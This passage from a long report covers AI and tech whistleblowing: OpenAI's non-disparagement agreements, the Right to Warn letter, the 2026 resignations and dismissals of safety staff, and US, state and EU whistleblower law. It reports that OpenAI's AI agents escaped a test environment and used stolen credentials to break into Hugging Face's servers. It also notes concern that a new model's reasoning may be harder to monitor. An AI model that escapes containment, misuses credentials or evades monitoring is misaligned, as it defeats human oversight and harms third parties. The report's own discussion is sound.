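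### Making the research compulsory

People usually reply that governments should take the choice away from companies. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II*, which made a similar comparison for Snap and YouTube, argues that platforms already have the means to assess risk and lack only the motivation. It calls for regulators and courts to require platforms to publish figures showing whether their safety measures work.

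A reporting rule that specifies what companies must measure avoids the danger Zhang saw in a duty to report only what they happen to find. For example, a regulator could require every large platform to ask a random sample of teenagers each quarter whether they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, as Arturo Béjar's survey did, and to publish the answers. A company that skipped the survey would break the law, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

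Europe's vaguer rule has produced two rounds of reports that contain little about results. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments and independent audits, but Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that neither TikTok's assessment nor its audit considered whether its screen-time tools worked. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and it also criticised the company's risk assessment. The act has therefore given regulators something to enforce, but only after those two rounds of reports.

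Access for outside researchers would help in another way, because they can ask questions the company would rather avoid, but it has been slow to arrive. In October 2025, the Commission made preliminary findings against both Meta and TikTok over researcher access and said researchers often received partial or unreliable data, according to *EC finds Meta and TikTok breached transparency rules under DSA*. Even good access to public posts would not have revealed how many groomers Instagram recommended to minors, since only Meta held that information.

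Compulsory research would therefore remove much of the incentive to stay ignorant about known dangers. It would help less with new ones, because a regulator can only order studies it has thought of. Staff are often the first to notice a problem that no rule mentions, and whether they investigate it will still depend partly on how their employer responds to what they find.

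## What has happened when people inside AI companies spoke out?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat six days after a journalist revealed it, which is one of the clearest changes AI insiders have brought about. Since then, staff at AI companies have written open letters, testified to the Senate and resigned in public. Most have offered opinions and forecasts instead of documents. Their warnings have drawn a lot of attention, but it is hard to trace many changes to them. OpenAI dismissed several safety staff in 2026, and the two sides disagree about why.

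### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, after a period of work. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that from at least 2017 the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. If they refused, OpenAI threatened to take back their vested equity, which they had already earned, or to make it impossible to sell. People who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any harm they later did to OpenAI's finances or reputation.

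The practice stayed secret for years because the agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed it on May 17, 2024, in an article that Willison (2024) quoted the same day. Vox then published internal documents, which *OpenAI: Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) examines in detail. OpenAI had given some people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60. When employees objected to the threat against their equity, the company warned instead that it might shut them out of tender offers, the occasional events in which staff can sell their shares to investors. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so people who were shut out would have been unable to turn their shares into cash.

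A lawyer who drafts such contracts told Mowshowitz that employees with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause when they leave, but that a seven-day deadline was unacceptable. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Companies usually buy silence with extra money, as Facebook tried to do when it offered Sophie Zhang severance pay, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away what people had already earned.

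Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, he put about $2 million at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said publicly that he had refused, and Piper's reporting followed.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. In a statement quoted by Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the provision. Vox responded with documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI's holding company sweeping powers over employees' equity. The threat therefore rested on more than one sentence in the exit paperwork. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about it, because chief executives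 sign many documents they have not read closely.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on May 23, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, it also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released people from existing promises unless they were mutual. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and begun updating its documents in April, so it might have made the change anyway, but Vox found the old terms in a document dated April 29. The press coverage probably caused the release, and at the very least sped it up.

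Mowshowitz pointed out that the message didn't mention tender offers and might not legally bind OpenAI. AIWI cites a LessWrong estimate that the agreements had covered more than 500 former employees, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The rest may have been released without announcing it, since most people have little reason to. But anyone still bound cannot say so, which makes OpenAI's promise difficult to check from outside.

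### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, but only one of those, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at either company. All four signatories who were then at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise four things:

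- not to use non-disparagement agreements, or threats to employees' equity, against people who criticise the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

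The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. Releasing a document about a model's dangerous abilities might also help someone misuse those abilities. To address these concerns, the signatories agreed that people should use the anonymous process first, once it existed, and should never release more confidential information than necessary.

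The letter contained no new facts about any model, so it was more a protest than a disclosure. AIWI credits Kokotajlo and the other signatories with influencing California's 2025 AI safety law and a whistleblower bill in Congress, but concedes that the direct link is unknown. Both measures deal with the problem the letter described. The letter probably helped put whistleblower protection on the agenda, but it is harder to say whether legislators would have left it out without the letter.

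The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI insiders had filed a complaint with the SEC saying the company's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. They said the agreements required employees to give up any whistleblower reward and to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule already forbids contracts that stop people from reporting to it, so these insiders, unlike the letter's signatories, could name a rule they thought OpenAI had broken. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action.

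In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, who had also led the hearings on Instagram. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also testified. Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced models. An auditor could check that claim against the company's records, unlike a forecast about future AI. But Congress had not assigned any agency to check it, and two years later it was still debating whether to protect AI whistleblowers.

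### A dismissal and several resignations in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

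Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions. They are right that it would be hard to prove, because the timing alone does not show that OpenAI punished her. An executive can object to a product and also treat a colleague badly. OpenAI's accusation is at least more specific than the "poor performance" that Meta cited when it dismissed Zhang and others, so an employment tribunal or court could test it.

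In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models.

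Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

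Several people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. No serving Facebook employee gave Frances Haugen comparable public support. The Anthropic employees' agreement made Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe much more credible, but it could not show that the developers' forecast was right. One senior House Democrat told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

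Coxon disclosed few facts about either company. He told ABC News (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026) that staff in every part of the companies now discussed the big risks about twice a week. He also said he had not hoped for a large response and that the time was right.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, though the Republican leaders of the House gave no sign of planning to act. The speaker of the New York City Council, which was considering a set of AI bills, asked Coxon to testify on October 5, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

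Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown across the industry. The same day, Altman said it was "a great idea" to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The timing suggests that Coxon hurried both men along, although the open letter had already asked for a slowdown in July and Altman was following a step that Anthropic had taken first. The Hugging Face break-in may have had more influence than Coxon did, since it also contributed to his decision to resign.

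Two other researchers, Joe Benton and Josh Engels, resigned in September. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports wrote that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson was well placed to judge the culture, but an example of something that a published safety report had left out would be more useful to outsiders.

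### The October dismissals

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company. They denied wrongdoing and said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

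Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined internal records and published a report in late August. Jasmine Wang, the third employee, managed safety programs. The three give different reasons for their dismissals.

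| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Mikita Balesni, who also worked on agreements between AI companies | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Senior staff knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
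| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policies (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Korbak says he received only a spoken explanation,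 with no details.

The dispute over METR depends on what Korbak had permission to share. Investigators need a contact who can answer their questions frankly, so he must have had authority to tell METR a lot. OpenAI could still have put some material off limits, such as the design of unreleased models. But Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". If that is right, Korbak may not have broken any rule that existed when he spoke to METR. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish the findings of a personnel investigation, which might reveal the information it wants to protect, but they don't prevent it from telling Korbak privately which policy he broke and when. METR declined to comment on the firings.

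Wang's case has little to do with METR and would be easier to resolve. Her requests to the IT department should have left a record, and the executive would know whether she reported the email promptly.

The researchers also deny leaking the information behind a September 1 story in The Information, which reported that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning in words, and staff can read this text for signs that a model plans to do something harmful. Balesni had been trying to persuade companies to keep this reasoning readable. He and his colleagues say the article undermined that work, so they had no motive to leak. That is plausible, though another safety researcher might have thought publicity would help.

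In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah stress the timing of the firings. Altman endorsed wider access for outside evaluators on September 12. On September 29, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Journal reported the firings two days later. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the dates are correct. The timing does not prove that OpenAI acted in bad faith, since a company can welcome evaluators and still decide which employees may give them confidential material. But an employee who deals with evaluators now has good reason to ask for written permission before answering a difficult question.

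All three say that before they lost their jobs, they were doing ordinary work with outsiders whom OpenAI had chosen or senior staff knew about. None says they were blowing the whistle. This could make it harder for them to claim protection as whistleblowers, even if OpenAI treated them unfairly.

Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and set clear rules for working with outside groups. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. Neither side had changed its account by October 23, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the dispute, and neither appears to have published new evidence since.

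### What 22 earlier cases have in common

AIWI has published the largest collection of AI whistleblower cases, with help from Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers. AIWI found more than 70 cases and chose 22 that concerned AI safety or frontier AI companies. Six involve people who gave their names, and 16 rest on anonymous sources who spoke to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI last updated its findings in March 2026, so they do not cover Coxon or the October dismissals. It asked the whistleblowers to review the case studies but did not contact the companies.

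Haugen's case and the one that covers Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter are the best known of the six named cases.

| Whistleblower | Concern | What followed | Personal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google, 2018 | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project | Resigned |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Executives blocked her research on the risks of language models | A public petition, questions from Congress and changes to Google's AI ethics teams | Left Google, which disputed that it had fired her |
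| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla, from 2021 | The safety of Tesla's driver-assistance software | A recall of 2 million vehicles | Won two court cases and about £10,000, but was still unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Violent and sexual pictures from an image generator | Microsoft added safeguards | Still at Microsoft |

Most of the six people first raised their concerns internally. AIWI says that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect, and almost any well-known whistleblower will attract some. The collection also draws on public sources, so it is less likely to include people whose warnings had no effect.

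AIWI can also give whistleblowers too much credit. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act were already in draft when Haugen testified, though AIWI says her testimony directly shaped both. Krupski's reports may have contributed to the Tesla recall, though the American regulator had been investigating the software since August 2021.

The anonymous cases are a better guide to what worries staff now. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for five. In one case, insiders said OpenAI had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former workers said xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children at users' request. The counts depend partly on where journalists have sources, so they don't show that OpenAI and xAI behave worse than other companies. But the sources in all 16 cases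 chose anonymity, which suggests that many people inside these companies still expect retaliation.

### Forecasts and documents

Snowden and Haugen disclosed documents that outsiders could read and interpret for themselves. Saunders gave a factual account without documents, and Coxon mostly gave his judgement. Their expertise makes their opinions worth hearing, but other experts disagree with them, and a legislator has no easy way to decide who is right.

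Leaked documents have had clearer effects in AI too. Vox obtained OpenAI's exit agreements, and the company backed down within days. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. AIWI reports that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and that a Senate investigation followed. Both leaks exposed current practices that the companies could stop immediately.

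Copying more files could create new dangers, because the documents that would best support an AI insider's warning about a dangerous model may also describe how to build or misuse it. Snowden's reporters faced a similar problem with spying methods, but they could usually black out the details. Redaction may work less well for a safety test if the dangerous details are also the evidence. An insider can sometimes avoid this problem by revealing that a model failed a test and that the company released it anyway, without revealing how the test works.

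### Why AI cases are harder

Wylie and Haugen described harm that had happened or was still happening. Many AI insiders worry about a disaster that may never occur. If a company listens to them and prevents it, they may seem to have exaggerated. The Hugging Face break-in gave them a real event to point to, but only after the agents had escaped.

Often, nobody has broken a law either. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether American law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the break-in and warned a government agency, because most private-sector protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Zhang had much the same problem with the fake accounts she found at Facebook.

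The risk of losing money still discourages people from speaking out, even though OpenAI has dropped its threat to take back vested equity. Staff who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested equity, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company, so speaking out can be expensive even without a non-disparagement agreement.

The relevant teams are also small, so only a few people will know the results of a particular safety test, and fewer still will have dealt with a particular evaluator. AIWI describes a February 2026 report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT to find leakers. Its security team could use the tool to compare a news article with staff emails, Slack messages and internal documents and identify who had access to the information. Companies have a legitimate interest in finding people who steal trade secrets, but the tool works just as well for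 finding someone who reports a danger. It also makes anonymity less secure than it was for Haugen.

### Why some things are easier

AI insiders do not have to persuade people that AI is important. Few people noticed Zhang's warnings, while Coxon reached a huge audience with one post. That attention may fade, as it did after Snowden. The most alarming version of a warning also gets the most attention, which gives insiders a reason to overstate what they know.

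Published safety commitments are probably more useful. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to Superalignment, its team for controlling future AI systems. The following year, in an article that Mowshowitz discusses, Fortune reported that the team had never received it. Any insider with access to the computing records could compare what OpenAI had promised with what the team got, and could reveal the difference without forecasting anything or publishing any code.

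Haugen's lawyers used the same method against Facebook, but the company had made few precise promises about teenagers' wellbeing. AI companies have published many more promises about safety. Some are precise enough to check, such as a promise of a fixed share of computing power, and others are too vague for an insider to show they have been broken. Altman's remark about evaluators is closer to the vague kind, because "employee-like access" could mean almost anything until OpenAI says which records evaluators may open and whom they may question.

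## What legal protection would an AI insider have today?

An AI insider has the strongest legal protection when reporting lawbreaking to a government agency, and almost none when going straight to the press. Protection for warnings about dangers that break no law falls in between. New York protects many such warnings, while California protects them only when they come from certain safety staff and concern a catastrophic danger. No federal statute was written for AI staff. Congress has several proposals that would change this, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

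| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, legal fees, an early court order against retaliation |
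| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Suspected violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone for awards, employees for job protection | Suspected securities violations | The SEC | Double back pay, and an award if the SEC collects enough |
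| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud on shareholders | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | Trade secrets that bear on a suspected violation | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office | Set by national law, with the burden of proof on the employer |

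### California's two laws

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, ranks section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, because most of those companies have their headquarters in the state. The section covers employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of the law, even if they are wrong. Employers may not adopt a rule that stops employees from taking such information to the government, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*.

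The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It also has an exception for trade secrets, noted in *Section § 1101*, a plain-language summary of the code. Its greatest weakness for AI staff is that it protects them only if they suspect a violation of a law or regulation, and until recently few laws dealt with dangerous models.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, placed new legal duties on AI companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The developer must not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within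 15 days. A precise promise in a large developer's framework is therefore binding, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of it to a government agency. This protection may help whistleblowers more than SB 53's own whistleblower provisions.

That part protects warnings about danger even if the company has broken no law, but only from "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. An earlier version of the bill included contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis.

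The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
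- escaping the control of its developer or user

A cyberattack that a person directs therefore doesn't count, however much damage it does. LawAI also objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short, and that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened separately. A worried employee has to estimate a death toll before knowing whether the law applies, though the high threshold spares the state from handling every disagreement about a model.

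Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and must share reports with its directors every quarter, except with any director accused in them. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint. But the law doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier because few people are allowed to use the channel. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim.

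An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge can also block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other staff into silence. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company this large, but an employee's claim for lost pay could cost it far more.

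SB 53 is less clear about what happens after a report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under the statute, so private conversations like those Frances Haugen had with senators might be unprotected. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year from January 2027, which should provide the first official information on how staff are using the law.

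### States and contracts where danger is enough

Since January 2022, New York's Labor Law section 740 has protected people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. Staff may report to a manager or to a public body, including a legislature, but must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before reporting outside the company. They can skip that step if, for example, they reasonably expect managers to destroy evidence.

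The state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places duties on frontier developers similar to those in SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It has no whistleblower section of its own, but staff in New York who report a breach of it will be able to rely on section 740.

Illinois also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger, but few frontier AI staff work there. Some Californians may have similar protection, which California law does not give them, because their employer sells services to the federal government. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal law that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, including substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. They can report to members of Congress and inspectors general. A court might require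 the danger to have some connection with the government contract, and the law excludes work for intelligence agencies, but it is still worth checking whether a company's federal contracts give its staff this protection.

### Investors, gag clauses and trade secrets

Securities law applies throughout the United States and offers rewards to whistleblowers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people.

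Dodd-Frank also protects employees from retaliation, but only if they have already reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before he contacted the agency. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the act did not protect him.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers internal reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that it may protect staff of publicly traded companies with AI products if their disclosure concerns securities fraud. The Act generally does not cover privately held companies such as OpenAI. An employee there who wants federal protection should therefore report to the SEC before complaining to a manager, although most whistleblowers go to a manager first.

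SEC Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI insiders relied on in their 2024 complaint, forbids threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reports to the agency. It covers private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. But the rule doesn't help someone whose information has nothing to do with securities.

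A report may also contain trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a person who reports confidentially immune from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law. This immunity doesn't prevent an employer from firing the person, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files the person had no right to open. It also doesn't cover a warning about a danger that involves no violation of the law, so a New York employee whose job is protected could still face a trade secret claim.

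### Europe's AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In Europe, a company that ignores a grave danger from such a model may therefore be committing a breach that its staff can report. An American employee often has to show that a separate law forbids the company's conduct or that the danger passes a legal threshold.

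The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office can demand information from developers, and the Commission can fine them.

The directive covers far more people than California law does, including contractors, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for helping. But it works through national laws. An engineer in Paris who was fired for reporting to the AI Office could ask a French court to undo the dismissal. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same report, but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

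### Going straight to the press

None of these laws generally protects a person who takes a company's secrets straight to a journalist. Boeing, for example, dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. In 2011 a federal appeals court, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld the dismissals because Sarbanes-Oxley lists the people to whom employees may report, and journalists are not on the list. Haugen therefore had less certain protection for giving documents to the press.

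The exceptions are limited:

- The EU directive can protect public disclosure, mainly when official reports have failed or the danger is imminent.
- British law, which matters to Google DeepMind's staff in London, can protect a disclosure to the press if it was reasonable in the circumstances and meets other strict conditions.
- American labour law lets most workers below management discuss their pay and working conditions with reporters, but this would rarely cover a model's danger to the public.
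- US government employees may tell the press about a substantial and specific danger, provided the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release.

A federal scientist who tests AI models may therefore have more freedom to speak to a newspaper than the engineers who built them.

### The proposals in Congress

Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025 with Democrat Chris Coons and four others. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security flaws that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a manager.

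Under the bill, a person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the person could take the case to a federal jury. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration. The limits on contracts address a tactic that companies already use. Meta, for example, used both arbitration and a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

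The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had asked the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee to support the bill. The bill was still in that committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and will expire when the new Congress meets in January.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues consider the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Offering an amendment achieves little by itself. On June 24 the Senate ordered dozens of amendments to the same bill to "lie on the table", meaning that senators could take them up later (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the amendment had not become law.

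The Great American AI Act is a broader draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It contains whistleblower protections but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft could help staff in states with weak laws and hurt those in California. If Congress cancelled the duties in SB 53, section 1102.5 would no longer protect employees who report breaches of them. The effect would depend on the wording, since Congress could override safety rules and leave state employment law alone.

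In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). These duties would make the whistleblower bill more useful, because staff could report a breach as a violation of federal law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

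Gitau and colleagues support Grassley's bill but find several gaps. The bill would not protect most researchers at outside evaluators, because they work for the evaluator, not the company whose model they test. It does not mention equity, which makes up about half of a typical Anthropic engineer's pay, according to self-reported figures. It also does not stop a company from withdrawing support for a foreign employee's visa. Leaving out evaluators seems especially hard to justify, since companies are giving them more access and they may be the first outsiders to discover that a published test result is false.

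### How serious must a danger be?

The argument for the "substantial and specific danger" standard is that law develops more slowly than technology. Bullock and Arnold recall that when the file-sharing service Napster started in 1999, nobody was sure whether it was legal, and courts took years to decide. If an AI model presents a new danger, an employee should not have to wait for the law to be settled before warning the government.

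The standard is also familiar, because federal employees have relied on it for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe. For example, Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling The Washington Post in 2003 that staff shortages were endangering the public. An appeals court held that judges should consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

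Those factors would favor some warnings from AI staff over others. A test showing that a named model helps novices make a poison describes a specific danger. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would probably be too general, even if he was right. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill will probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. The bill would therefore do little for some of the people most worried about AI, unless they could connect their fears to a particular system or decision.

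An employer might reply that the standard is too vague, because every powerful model presents some danger and engineers disagree about how much. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, companies could steal trade secrets by hiring competitors' staff, and dangerous technical details could reach people who would misuse them. These risks are a good argument against protecting unlimited public disclosure, but a weaker one against Grassley's bill, which covers only reports to the government or within the company.

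Gitau and colleagues raise a different objection, to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they want Congress to delete. They argue that an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response to it, while a company could cite any response as a defence. The wording does invite such arguments, but the bill also protects anyone who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond properly, so the employee would not have to prove the failure itself. Deleting the phrase would still be sensible, because a junior researcher may know about a danger without knowing what executives have done about it.

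### A false statement to investors

Suppose a privately held AI company in San Francisco is selling shares. It tells investors that its new model passed a safety test of whether it would help people make biological weapons. An engineer who works on the billing system opens a document that all staff can read and finds that the model failed.

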